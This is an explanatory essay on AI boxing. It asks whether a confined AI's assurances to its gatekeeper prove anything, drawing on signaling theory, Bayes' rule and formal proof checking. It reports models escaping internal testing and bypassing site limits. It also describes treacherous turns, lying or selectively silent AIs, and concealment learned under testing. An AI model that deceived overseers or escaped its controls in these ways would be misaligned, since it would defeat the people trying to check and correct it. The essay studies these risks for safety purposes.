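# Can a boxed AI be trusted to tell its gatekeeper the truth, and does the gatekeeper's willpower matter?

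## The sealed box, the gatekeeper and the questions in dispute

AI boxing is a proposal for handling an AI that may be dangerous. Its builders run it on a sealed computer whose only link to the outside is a message channel to a human gatekeeper, and they let it act in the wider world only once they think it is safe. Writers on AI have disputed the idea since at least the early 1990s. Much of the dispute is about whether the gatekeeper can believe what the AI says and can keep refusing to let it out.

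A 2002 web page by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of AI, opens with a short dialogue. Person1 proposes sealed hardware with a single communications channel to the original programmers. Person2 grants that this might hold an AI less intelligent than a human, but says that one far more intelligent would talk its way out however good the box's security, because "Humans are not secure." Person1 doesn't see how talk could make him open the box if he didn't want to. Person2 answers, "It would make you want to let it out." Person1 replies, "No matter what it says, I can always just say no." Person2 then proposes that they settle it by role-play, as Yudkowsky had already done with two volunteers.

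The *box* is the sealed computer with its one channel. The *gatekeeper* is the person who talks to the AI and has sole power to let it out. Yudkowsky adds that the gatekeeper must have the right to let it out as well as the physical ability, so a night janitor with a mobile phone doesn't count. *Release* is the gatekeeper's knowing, voluntary decision to let the AI act outside the box. An *aligned* AI wants what its overseers want, and a *misaligned* AI does not. Older texts use "Friendly" and "Unfriendly" for these. "Wants" is shorthand for what the system's choices tend to bring about, and implies nothing about feelings.

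An *oracle* is an AI that people use only to answer questions. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, studied it as one of the narrower and more promising ways to use a very intelligent system, but still found "considerable challenges" in controlling it. Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017), in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, use the word for any boxed AI that can affect its surroundings only by answering questions. They point out that even a perfectly sealed box doesn't fully contain the AI's influence, because its answers have effects.

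The AI is kept in a box because the gatekeeper does not know whether it is aligned. If she knew it was aligned, keeping it in would only waste its help, and if she knew it was misaligned, she would have little reason to leave it running. Person1 wants the AI to stay inside "until we were convinced it was safe", so some kind of evidence is supposed to justify letting it out. If the AI were never meant to leave, the box would not need a gatekeeper. The worry is that a misaligned AI could convince her it was safe just as an aligned one could.

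### Three questions that people run together

Arguments about boxing often shift between three questions that can have different answers: whether what the AI says is true, whether its words can persuade the gatekeeper to release it, and whether the gatekeeper's threat to destroy the box can influence the AI.

An honest AI might persuade its gatekeeper to release it with a sound argument, while a lying AI might fail because its gatekeeper has decided to keep the box shut whatever she hears. That decision doesn't help her judge whether a drug the AI describes will cure anyone. Willpower helps her keep the box shut but doesn't protect her from believing a false answer, and a gatekeeper proud of her firmness could easily assume it does both.

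Whether a threat to destroy the box if the AI lies will work depends on whether the AI minds being destroyed and expects the gatekeeper to go through with it. Even if it does mind and she would go through with it, the threat applies only to the lies she catches, so it helps least where she is least able to check what the AI tells her.

### Persuasion, trickery and technical escape

A boxed AI might come to act on the world in several ways, only some of which involve the gatekeeper's character. If the AI persuades the gatekeeper, she knowingly chooses to open the box. If it tricks her, she does something that frees the AI, or gives it influence outside, without deciding to free it. Yudkowsky's examples are a gatekeeper who types "You are out" in reply to an unrelated question, and one who accepts a complex blueprint for a manufacturing device that a real AI could obviously use to escape. He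 counts neither as letting the AI go. In a technical escape, the AI gets past the hardware or software without any decision by the gatekeeper.

Lies can be part of persuasion as well as trickery. If a gatekeeper opens the box because the AI has falsely assured her that it is aligned, she has been persuaded, because she knows she is opening the box even though she is wrong about the AI. In this case the questions of honesty and willpower are connected, since she would need much less willpower if she could tell true assurances from false ones.

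Each route needs a different defence. Technical escape is a problem for computer security, and honesty and resolve have little bearing on it. Resolve is a defence against persuasion, if a person can have enough of it. Neither computer security nor resolve helps a gatekeeper who intends to keep the box shut but follows advice whose effects she does not understand.

That last case is an old one. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993), a mathematician and novelist, asked readers to imagine being confined to a house, with a narrow data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. One minute for the masters would be nearly two years for the prisoner. Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that would also set him free. He was answering Eric Drexler, a writer on nanotechnology, who held that people could constrain such minds with rules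 or physical confinement, then examine their results and use them safely. Vinge's analogy assumes that the prisoner wants to leave and that the masters act on what he tells them. But the second assumption is hard to drop, because masters who ignored all the advice would have no reason to keep the prisoner.

### Safe but useless

*Can developers just keep the AI in a box?* (2025), a page in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, turns this last point into a general argument against boxing.

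It first concedes that stopping an AI from affecting the world is not difficult, since its builders could bury the computers in a dozen metres of concrete and let nobody near them. Such an AI would be "safe, but useless", because it would not cure cancer or transform engineering. Its builders want intellectual feats beyond any human, so they have to let something out of the box, if only designs and instructions. A request to invent a new technology already gives the AI a very rich channel of influence.

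Yudkowsky and Soares think it would be futile for the builders to inspect whatever comes through that channel if the AI is far more intelligent than its inspectors. They compare verifying that the AI's invention does what the AI promises, and nothing else, to trying to understand a machine from an advanced alien race with a strong incentive to trick its examiners. Suppose the AI may talk to only one person, Alice. To build something no human could have designed, she will almost certainly have to do many things she does not fully understand, and the AI will then be acting in the world through her.

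Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even if Alice has perfect resolve and keeps the box shut until she dies, the AI affects the world through her if she acts on its designs, and the builders lose the safety that they built the box to provide. Readers often take this for a claim that a clever enough AI could manipulate even the most suspicious gatekeeper. Yudkowsky and Soares think that it probably could, but they say that their point is more general. If they are right, a gatekeeper's willpower matters less than Person1 and Person2 both assumed, because the AI may not need to leave the box.

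The weak point is the step about inspection. The argument is strongest when Alice must act on something she cannot check, and much weaker when she can check it. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) mentions one example from November 2026, when a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, that he had found with an unreleased version of the company's AI, Claude. Mathematicians can check a proof step by step without trusting whoever wrote it. A new drug or machine is harder to check, since trials reveal what it does under trial conditions and perhaps little about what it will do later. A range of uses lies between the concrete tomb and the unchecked blueprint, some of them valuable and fairly safe, but Yudkowsky and Soares write as though there were almost none.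 They may well be right about the inventions they have in mind.

Another, blunter reply is that the box is flawed, but if an AI of unknown character is going to exist anyway, it would be no safer outside the box than inside. People use locks, passwords and seatbelts even though they know that all of them sometimes fail.

Some invented numbers help to show when this reply works. Suppose that a company's new AI has a 20% chance of being misaligned, that a misaligned AI does great harm if nothing stops it, and that a box with a gatekeeper stops it half the time. Without the box the chance of great harm is 20%. With the box it is 10%. That is a large gain from a bad box. But now suppose that the company, reassured by its box, switches on a riskier design that it would otherwise have shelved, one with a 50% chance of being misaligned. The chance of harm is then half of 50%, or 25%, which is worse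 than having no box and building the more cautious design. The break-even point is a design with a 40% chance of being misaligned. So a flawed box beats no box on safety provided that its owners remember that it is flawed. (The sum leaves out the price of boxing an aligned AI, whose help comes late or never.)

Yudkowsky and Soares can accept that arithmetic. They compare boxing a misaligned AI, which they think has little prospect of producing good outcomes, with building an AI that wants good outcomes in the first place, which they think is possible in principle. Seen this way, the dispute is much more about how far to rely on the box than about whether to have one.

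### Boxes in 2026

The fully sealed box with one person at the terminal is mostly a thought experiment. Yudkowsky and Soares call the idea that AI companies might keep advanced AI in a box "rather quaint", and that is fair given how the industry works. Companies give their leading systems access to the internet, let them run code and build them into software that reads people's email. They do so because an AI with more access earns more money, and a firm that kept its own system tightly confined would expect to lose ground to a less careful one. Millions of people talk to these systems, and none of those people is a gatekeeper in Yudkowsky's sense.

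AI companies have, however, brought back parts of the sealed box internally. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how models from both firms got out of internal testing and hacked other companies. In October, Anthropic cut its internal evaluations off from the live web after Claude had submitted real forms and worked around site restrictions, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). Two weeks later, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) reported that OpenAI was doing so for its frontier, or most capable, models. Those models now train on a stored copy of the web, according to *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (Kitson, 2026).

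The old trade-off between safety and usefulness also returned, this time as the expense of isolation. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI acknowledged that stricter isolation of its research had brought "great cost and delays". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, thought full separation would be even more expensive. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI заявляє, що більше не навчатиме свої моделі штучного інтелекту*, reports his view that cutting data centres off from the internet would in effect mean moving the research teams into them, in places such as Iowa. Adler doubted that the gain in safety would justify the burden for a company acting alone.

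These test environments differ from Yudkowsky's box. Whole teams and automated monitors watch them, and the escapes of 2026 were technical and didn't involve persuading a gatekeeper. The decision to release a finished model to the public is closer to the gatekeeper's, since the company has to judge whether the model is safe partly from what it says and does in tests. Mills reports, from more than two dozen sources, that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their strongest unreleased models can be released safely to the public, and that staff are debating whether to reserve future ones for internal use. One researcher told her that if companies go on to make models smarter than people, "they will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

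Keeping such a model in-house is like keeping the box shut, except that the company still uses the model, so staff who act on its answers are in Alice's position. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, adding that the company is responsible for how it uses models itself.

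## Why a boxed AI's assurances prove little by themselves

The easiest evidence of safety for a gatekeeper to get is the AI's own assurance. The standard objection is that she would hear the same assurance whether or not the AI was safe. Aligned and misaligned AIs both want to get out, the first to do more good and the second to do more of whatever it is after. Both are intelligent enough to work out what an aligned AI would say, and both can say it equally easily, so she can't tell from the assurance which one she has.

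Economists call this *pooling*. *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) surveys how people infer hidden facts from what others choose to show them. It defines a pooling equilibrium as one in which every type of sender sends the same signal, so the receiver learns nothing from it. An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour in which no party would gain by changing only its own part. In a separating equilibrium, each type sends a different signal, so the receiver learns which type sent it.

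The philosopher Nick Bostrom extended the point from an AI's words to its conduct in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In a passage that *Treacherous turns in the wild* (Muehlhauser, 2021) reproduces, Bostrom considers a plan to watch an AI in a sealed environment and release it if it behaves well. He objects that good behaviour in the box is "a convergent instrumental goal for friendly and unfriendly AIs alike", meaning that it serves almost any final aim. A misaligned AI would behave well until people could no longer stop it, then change course, a change Bostrom calls the treacherous turn.

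### The coin-flip challenge

Readers of LessWrong, a web forum where people discuss AI risk, turned the argument into a game. Their thread, *AI box*, began with a different puzzle, in which the AI gets a single line of text before the gatekeeper destroys it. One participant suspected that readers were judging the lines with hindsight and proposed a change. Each player would privately flip a coin and write as a friendly AI on heads or a paperclip maximizer, the standard example of an AI whose goal gives no weight to people, on tails. Readers would decide from the message alone whether to release the AI or destroy it.

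One entry recommended a line of research on making AI friendly and added, "But don't let me out, it's too likely that I'm unfriendly this time." The player who wrote it expected both friendly and hostile AIs to send this message, although it looks like something only a good AI would say. The player thought a hostile AI would send it in the hope of a small reward from a friendly AI released later. Another participant asked what would happen if the recommended research only seemed sound to humans and made the next AI hostile.

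Others thought the challenge impossible from the start. One wrote that a hostile AI will say "anything it thinks you think a Friendly AI would say". Another pointed out that any difference readers found between the entries would only show how well the human players could act. That is a fair criticism of the game as an experiment, though the game still illustrates the problem well. The same participant allowed one possible exception: an AI might be able to tell people something that would badly hurt its own prospects if it were hostile, such as a method of building friendly AI that they could recognise as sound. The gatekeeper would then be relying on her ability to judge the method, and the AI's assurance would add nothing.

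### The assurance in numbers

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, shows why a boxed AI's claim to be safe proves little by itself. A gatekeeper multiplies the prior odds that the AI is safe by the chance that a safe AI would say "I am safe", divided by the chance that a misaligned one would. If both would always say it, the ratio is 1, so a gatekeeper who starts at 50% stays at 50%.

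Suppose the misaligned AI fails to give this assurance 5% of the time. The ratio is then 1 to 0.95, and the probability that the AI is safe rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.475), or about 51%. The table repeats the calculation for other failure rates.

| How often a misaligned AI fails to say "I am safe" | Probability of safety after hearing it |
|---|---|
| Never | 50% |
| 5% | 51% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 90% | 91% |
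| 99% | 99% |

For the assurance to carry real weight, misaligned AIs would have to be very bad at giving it.

The question may still be worth asking, because in this example only a misaligned AI ever fails to say that it is safe, so a failure to say so would show that the AI is misaligned. The gatekeeper has a 2.5% chance (half of 5%) of getting that result. The other 97.5% of the time she learns little, and the danger is that she takes the absence of a confession for a good result.

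Asking more questions helps only if a misaligned AI has a fresh chance of slipping each time. If that chance were 5%, the AI would get through a hundred questions without a slip only about 0.6% of the time, and a clean record would raise the probability of safety above 99%. If instead 5% of misaligned AIs always slip and the rest never do, the hundredth answer adds nothing to the first. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) describes earlier work by Chen and colleagues in which repeated testing does help. An overseer runs many tests without revealing which tasks are real, the AI remembers its past imperfectly, and misaligned AIs either slip eventually or behave well to avoid detection. An AI that has worked out the right answer once and can work it out again is closer to the case where further questions add nothing.

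The 5% is invented, and training can change the real figure. In *AuditBench* (2026), researchers trained language models to play fictitious AIs, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, ranging from flattery to secret geopolitical loyalties. They then trained the models not to confess, and the models admitted their behaviour less often. A developer who penalises alarming answers could accidentally do the same, and would then hear more assurances without having a safer AI.

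### Cheap talk

Economists call a message *cheap talk* if the sender gives up nothing to send it, it binds no one and it cannot be checked. Cheap talk can still convey information. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), the founding paper on the subject, showed that how much it can convey depends on how closely the two parties' interests agree.

A version of their model applies to a boxed AI. Suppose the AI knows how much outside access would be best from the gatekeeper's point of view, on a scale from 0 to 1, while she considers every value equally likely. The AI always wants 0.12 more than the best amount. If she took its reports at face value, it would add 0.12 to each. If she learned to subtract 0.12, it would add 0.24, and so on, so exact reports can't last.

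The gatekeeper can trust a vague report. Suppose the AI can say only "low", for anything below 0.26, or "high", for anything above. The gatekeeper responds with the middle of the range, which is 0.13 or 0.63. When the right amount is exactly 0.26, the AI would like 0.38, which is 0.25 away from both responses, so it has no preference between the two words. When the right amount is below 0.26, the AI does better by saying "low", and when it is above, by saying "high". It therefore has an interest in telling the truth, but only about which side of 0.26 the right amount is on.

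The closer the AI's interests are to the gatekeeper's, the more precise its report can be. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) gives the largest number of ranges the AI can distinguish at several sizes of bias: seven at 0.01, four at 0.04, three at 0.08 and two at 0.12. The paper's formula also implies that at a bias of 0.25 or more, only one range is left, and because it covers the whole scale, the message carries no information.

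Assurances are even less useful for deciding whether to release the AI, because a friendly AI and a hostile one both want to be released. If any message made the gatekeeper more likely to open the box, both would send it, so an unchecked statement gives her no good reason to do so. Committing in advance to a rule about what it will report would not help a fully hostile AI. *Truth Revelation, Information Hiding, or Misinformation* (Kazıklı, Gezici and Yüksel, 2026) studies senders who can make such commitments. It finds that the sender reveals everything when the parties' payoffs are fully aligned, and that its messages carry no information when the payoffs are completely opposed.

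Shared interests make honest exchange possible but don't guarantee it. Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Cheap Talk*, note that there is always an equilibrium in which the exchange reveals nothing, which economists call a babbling equilibrium. If a gatekeeper ignores everything the AI says, even an aligned AI has no reason to choose its words carefully, and the gatekeeper then has good reason to keep ignoring them.

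Signals work better when the wrong type of sender would find them hard or impossible to send. Sobel gives the example of a firm that offers a warranty, which is cheaper to honour if the goods are sound. A misaligned AI, however, can type an assurance into a terminal as easily as an aligned one can. An answer that the gatekeeper can check for herself is the closest a boxed AI can come to a signal that a misaligned one couldn't send.

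Speakers don't always follow the theory. Hasani Balyani and colleagues had eight language models play the sender in the game with the 0-to-1 scale, and collected 39,569 messages. The models mostly stated the true value plus their bias instead of blurring their reports into ranges. With a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of the reports fell within 0.002 of that sum. A receiver who knows the bias can subtract it, so the exaggeration gained the models nothing. People also tend to reveal more than the theory predicts, according to experiments surveyed in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026).

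This is mildly encouraging, but the models' bias came from a line in their instructions, which is very different from an AI wanting to get out. The models were also able to be strategic. When the researchers told them how many ranges the best strategy used, the reasoning models (those that work through a problem before answering) stated a correct range in 20% to 99% of their messages.

### Would both really say the same?

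The pooling argument assumes that an aligned AI wants to be released, but it might not. It might think its makers could have got its goals wrong, or it might care more about leaving the decision to people than about the good it could do outside. Such an AI might ask to stay in the box.

An AI's request to stay in its box can be evidence that it is aligned only if the gatekeeper never rewards the request with release. If she takes the AI at its word and keeps the box closed, a misaligned AI that needs to get out has no reason to make the same request. But if she treats the request as a sign of good character and opens the box, making it becomes the best way out. Even if she never opens the box, a misaligned AI might still ask to stay in if it can get what it wants through the advice it gives.

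Even an AI's willingness to be shut down might not show that it can be trusted. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from Bostrom's book, describes an AI that expects its makers to replace it with another that has similar goals. It might not mind being shut down, and might malfunction in an interesting or reassuring way so that the engineers who examine it draw the wrong lesson and trust its successor more.

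The argument also assumes that a misaligned AI can imitate an aligned one, and some can't or don't. Training a language model on narrow data can make it misaligned across many subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) found that such models describe themselves as more harmful, and that their descriptions move back towards alignment after corrective training. Asking these models therefore yields evidence, though how much seems to vary. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) found that self-reports don't always match behaviour, depending on the subject of the narrow training. We can't infer much from either result about a model with a reason to hide its misalignment, and the first paper warns that a model capable of strategy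 might misreport.

Weakness is also less of a safeguard than it sounds, because imitation doesn't require understanding. Muehlhauser retells a case from simulated evolution in which the computer scientist Charles Ofria tried to stop digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. After each mutation, he measured the mutant's copying speed in an isolated test environment and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. Copying speeds levelled off, then began to rise again, because the organisms had evolved to recognise the test inputs and stop copying during the test. When Ofria made the inputs match normal conditions, the organisms evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up their copying, so some still passed. His deletions had selected for organisms that passed the test, without any of them understanding what he wanted. Training that penalises bad answers could select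 for concealment in a similar way.

A misaligned AI may also share the gatekeeper's interests on some questions. If the building is on fire, the AI wants her to know, so she can believe its warning. On other questions, it may reveal some of the truth because doing so serves its own aims. Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, model a person who must guess the answers to a series of yes-or-no questions, advised by an AI that wants her to guess "yes" as often as possible. They prove that if the AI pursues this aim as well as it can, her score can be at most one and a half times what she would get by ignoring it. If the answers are statistically independent of one another, she gains nothing from the advice.

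A report that fits everything the gatekeeper already knows also doesn't show that the AI is on her side. Fudenberg and Liang give a medical example. Doctors know that a risky treatment will help 40% of patients, but not which ones. Some trait splits the patients into groups of 40% and 60%. Suppose the treatment helps everyone in the smaller group and nobody in the larger one. A misaligned AI can report that it helps nobody in the smaller group and two thirds of the larger one. Two thirds of 60% is 40%, so the false report agrees with what the doctors know, and they treat the larger group instead of the smaller one.

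If each correct treatment scores plus one and each mistaken one minus one, honest advice scores 40 points per hundred patients, the lie scores minus 60, and ignoring the AI scores zero. Assuming the AI is either aligned and honest or misaligned and telling this lie, the doctors should use it only if they think it more than 60% likely to be aligned. An assurance might raise their estimate from 50% to 51%, which is still too low.

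### Honesty and alignment

The definition of alignment doesn't require an AI to be honest, although the aligned AI has told the truth so far. One reply to the coin-flip challenge notes that "Friendliness doesn't mean not manipulative." An aligned AI that could save thousands of lives for each day it spent outside might decide that giving a false proof of its own safety was justified if it got out sooner. A misaligned AI could also be honest, which would make it easier to deal with, since it would admit it was misaligned when asked.

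A gatekeeper who catches the AI in a lie has therefore learned less about its goals than she might think. If aligned AIs would lie to get out about as often as misaligned ones, the lie is no better evidence of its goals than its assurance was. The lie does give her reason not to rely on what the AI says, and that may be reason enough to keep it boxed.

An AI can also leave the gatekeeper with a false belief without lying. Suppose it has designed a drug that causes heart failure two years after treatment. It lies if it knows this and says the drug is harmless. It misleads her with a true statement if it says that no patient fell ill during the one-year trial, expecting her to conclude that none will. It is selectively silent if it describes the benefits and leaves out the heart failure. If it has the biology wrong and says the drug is harmless because it believes so, it makes an honest error.

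*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most earlier theory into models in which speakers can withhold information but not lie, and cheap-talk models, in which they can lie freely. A gatekeeper would much prefer an AI of the first kind, because she could ask whether it was aligned and treat any answer short of "yes" as a "no". An AI that mistakenly believed it was aligned would still get past her.

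Deceit and error can be hard to tell apart from outside. *Information-theoretic Distinctions Between Deception and Confusion* (2025) compares two gardens that don't match what their owner wanted, one because an AI's goals have drifted and the other because an AI behaves well only under inspection. An owner who visits occasionally sees much the same problems in both. Clearer instructions might correct the drift, but deception calls for unpredictable or continuous checks. Which failure occurred makes no difference to the patients who take the drug. Even a perfect lie detector would catch only outright lies, and the gatekeeper could approve the drug after hearing only sincere, accurate statements.

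## When an answer can be used without trusting the AI that gave it

If a boxed AI tells its gatekeeper that 8,633 is 89 times 97, she can check by multiplying the two numbers. Finding the factors may have been hard, but checking them is easy. The product is the same whether the AI is aligned, misaligned or faulty, so she can use the answer without trusting the AI, that is, without believing the statement because of who made it.

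By Bayes' rule, an assurance that almost any AI would give barely changes the odds that it is true. Suppose instead that a true answer always passes the gatekeeper's test and a false one passes once in a thousand times. If she thought an answer was as likely to be false as true, she can be 99.9% sure of it once it has passed. But that confidence is justified only if the one-in-a-thousand rate also applies to false answers that a very intelligent AI chose because they might pass. A test that catches honest mistakes may be much worse at catching those.

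### A proof that computers have checked

Mathematics comes closest to letting people use an answer without trusting the AI that gave it. In *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, Sarma and Hay (2017) suggested that safety researchers start with oracles that answer only mathematical questions, and link them to theorem provers, programs that verify each step of an argument from stated axioms. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. This takes so many steps that it needs a computer. Most mathematicians who check proofs this way use a language called Lean and its shared library, Mathlib, which holds nearly 300,000 theorems.

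The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 is the clearest case so far. Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who found it with Claude, released it as 17 million lines of Lean, which nobody could have read overnight. The Lean and Mathlib communities still certified it as correct the next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

They had confirmed that the formal statement of the hypothesis was the one in Mathlib, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors, and all got the same raw proof file. Two independent tools had found that the theorem it proved was exactly Mathlib's statement. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, had accepted every step.

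*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a separate check of all 175,187 files. The check found that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms, so the code contained no hidden unproved assumptions. On 25 November a team at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which six checkers also accepted.

None of this required judging Claude's character, but Claude was more involved in the checking than a suspicious gatekeeper might like. Rubinstein used a Claude tool to run his tests. According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, by Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), Claude also wrote con-leche, one of the checkers that the communities relied on, under close human supervision. Claude wrote the accompanying proof that con-leche cannot accept a contradiction if set theory is consistent.

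The AI is partly checking its own work, but other programs also checked it. Lean's official checker verified the proof about con-leche, and nanoda, a checker by the programmer Chris Bailey, independently accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A false proof would have had to get past those programs too.

The checkers are software, so they can have bugs. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) describes how a false, AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, passed Lean's official checker in July 2026 because of a bug that the developers have since fixed. Using several unrelated checkers makes such an accident much less likely.

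Checking on this scale also takes more than one person with their own computer. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematics blog Xena, describes how Anthropic asked the blogger to look at a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The blogger's computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic then provided a machine with 96 processor cores. A gatekeeper who has to borrow equipment from the AI's owner is trusting the owner a little, though not the AI.

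### What the check leaves to people

A proof checker establishes that a theorem follows from the axioms, but a person has to read the formal statement to find out whether it is the theorem people meant.

Xena gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which is the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Someone might type this into Lean using its natural numbers, and Lean would accept the statement as well formed. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

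That mistake would do little harm, since Lean would reject any attempt to prove a false sentence. A gatekeeper should worry more about a provable statement that is weaker than the one she had in mind. In October 2026 OpenAI released 290 mathematics papers with Lean code attached. Xena reports that in about 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" might well assume it. One of these papers announces a proof of a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper.

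The Riemann hypothesis was an easy case because experts had already agreed on the formal statement. Other statements depend on many more definitions. A recent formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about symmetry, uses about 5,600 lines of essential definitions from a library that an AI wrote. The blogger had not yet met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones carefully. If the AI that supplies the proof also supplies the definitions, the gatekeeper has to check the definitions herself or take them on trust.

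She also needs to remember which text the computer checked. An AI may give an explanation in ordinary language along with a formal proof, and the two can differ. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that in OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one. Even if the formal proof is sound, a gatekeeper who acts on the explanation is relying on something Lean didn't check.

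Alpöge avoided that problem by publishing no paper, which left mathematicians with a theorem they knew was true but couldn't explain. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts the full written argument at about 60,000 pages. Rubinstein, with help from three AI systems, had drafted a 265-page guide by 22 November, but it still rested on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove. This is a serious loss for mathematicians, who want a proof largely to learn why something is true, but it matters much less to a gatekeeper who only wants to know whether she can rely on the result.

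A checker can't control what people do with a true answer. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky's alarmed reaction to the proof. He could be alarmed without doubting any of the proof, because he thought the methods behind it should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including making better AI.

Checking a proof also requires care, because a file of Lean code is a program. The Xena blogger ran Anthropic's code in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer, in case it did something destructive. The Lean and Mathlib communities ran the proof checkers on a copy that could not execute anything. If a gatekeeper opened the AI's file carelessly, the code could let the AI out of the box before she learned whether the theorem was true.

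### From proofs to drugs

A person cannot write "this drug does patients more good than harm" in Lean, because it isn't a claim about mathematical objects. Some engineering claims are easier to formalize. Sarma and Hay note that engineers already use theorem provers on critical software and hardware designs, so a gatekeeper might demand a proof that a machine's control program never opens two particular valves at once. The proof would cover only what she had specified, and a misaligned AI designer could still make other parts of the machine harmful. Sarma and Hay warn that an oracle could give hard-to-verify answers that serve plans its user doesn't see.

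The gatekeeper may still know something that a false answer has to fit. If trials have shown that a treatment helps 40% of patients, the AI can't report that it helps 70% without being caught. Fudenberg and Liang used their treatment example to show that a lie can agree with everything the doctors know. They also built a model to find out how much such knowledge protects the gatekeeper.

The model has a human designer, who decides what information the AI gets, and an AI that is either aligned or misaligned. The designer knows what share of patients need the treatment. She picks an attribute, such as a pattern in the patients' heartbeats, and knows how common it is but not whether it is related to needing the treatment. The AI does know this, and it reports how many patients with the attribute and how many without it need the treatment. She then treats each group in which at least half the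 patients need it, according to the report. As before, each correct treatment scores 1 and each mistaken one scores minus 1.

An aligned AI always reports the truth. A misaligned AI tries to make the gatekeeper's score as low as possible, but its report must match the overall success rate and the group sizes, or she would catch it.

In the earlier example, 40% of patients are in need, and the two groups contain 40% and 60% of the patients. She averages 0.4 per patient after an honest report and −0.6 after the lie. If she ignores the AI and treats nobody, she averages 0.

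The lie works only if the reported need is large enough to fill more than half of the bigger group. If only 30% of patients needed treatment and the groups were 30% and 70%, the AI could claim a rate of at most 0.3 / 0.7, or 43%, for the bigger group, and she would not treat it. At worst, the AI could get her to treat the smaller group when nobody in it needed treatment, for a score of minus 0.3. When the success rate is below one third or, by symmetry, above two thirds, what the designer already knows rules out the worst lies.

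### Letting the AI influence only a few

At a success rate of 40%, the designer can get the same protection by choosing a rarer attribute. Suppose the attribute picks out 10% of patients. Even if the AI assigns all the need to the other 90%, the rate among them is only 0.4 / 0.9, or 44%, so she leaves them untreated. The AI can then affect only the 10% with the attribute. The table gives the best and worst scores per patient, from Fudenberg and Liang's formulas, for attributes of different rarity.

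| Share of patients the attribute picks out | Best score | Worst score |
|---|---|---|
| None (ignore the AI) | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| 10% | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| 19% | 0.19 | −0.19 |
| 25% | 0.25 | −0.45 |
| 40% (full trust) | 0.40 | −0.60 |

Up to just under 20%, each extra point of possible gain adds one point of possible harm. At 20%, the worst score suddenly drops to minus 0.4, because the AI can make it look as if half the patients in the larger group need treatment. Fudenberg and Liang call the position just below 20% the hedge point.

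The cap works whether or not the designer can detect a lie, but it makes an honest AI less useful to her. In every 100 patients, 40 need treatment. At the hedge point, an aligned AI can identify at most 20 of them, so at least 20 go untreated.

How much of this protection she should take depends on how likely she thinks the AI is to be misaligned. If that chance is m, her expected score is the best score weighted by 1 − m plus the worst score weighted by m. This is 0.4(1 − m) − 0.6m = 0.4 − m for full trust, 0.2(1 − m) − 0.2m = 0.2 − 0.4m for the hedge point, and zero for ignoring the AI. She should therefore trust it fully if m is below a third, use the hedge point if m is between a third and a half, and ignore it if m is above a half.

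When the doctors had to choose between trusting the AI fully and not at all, they needed to be more than 60% sure that it was aligned. With a small group, the threshold falls to 50%. At exactly 50%, no group of any size is worth the risk. If an assurance moved a gatekeeper from 50% to 51%, the gain would be 0.4 of a correct treatment per hundred patients, which is hardly a reason to run the AI.

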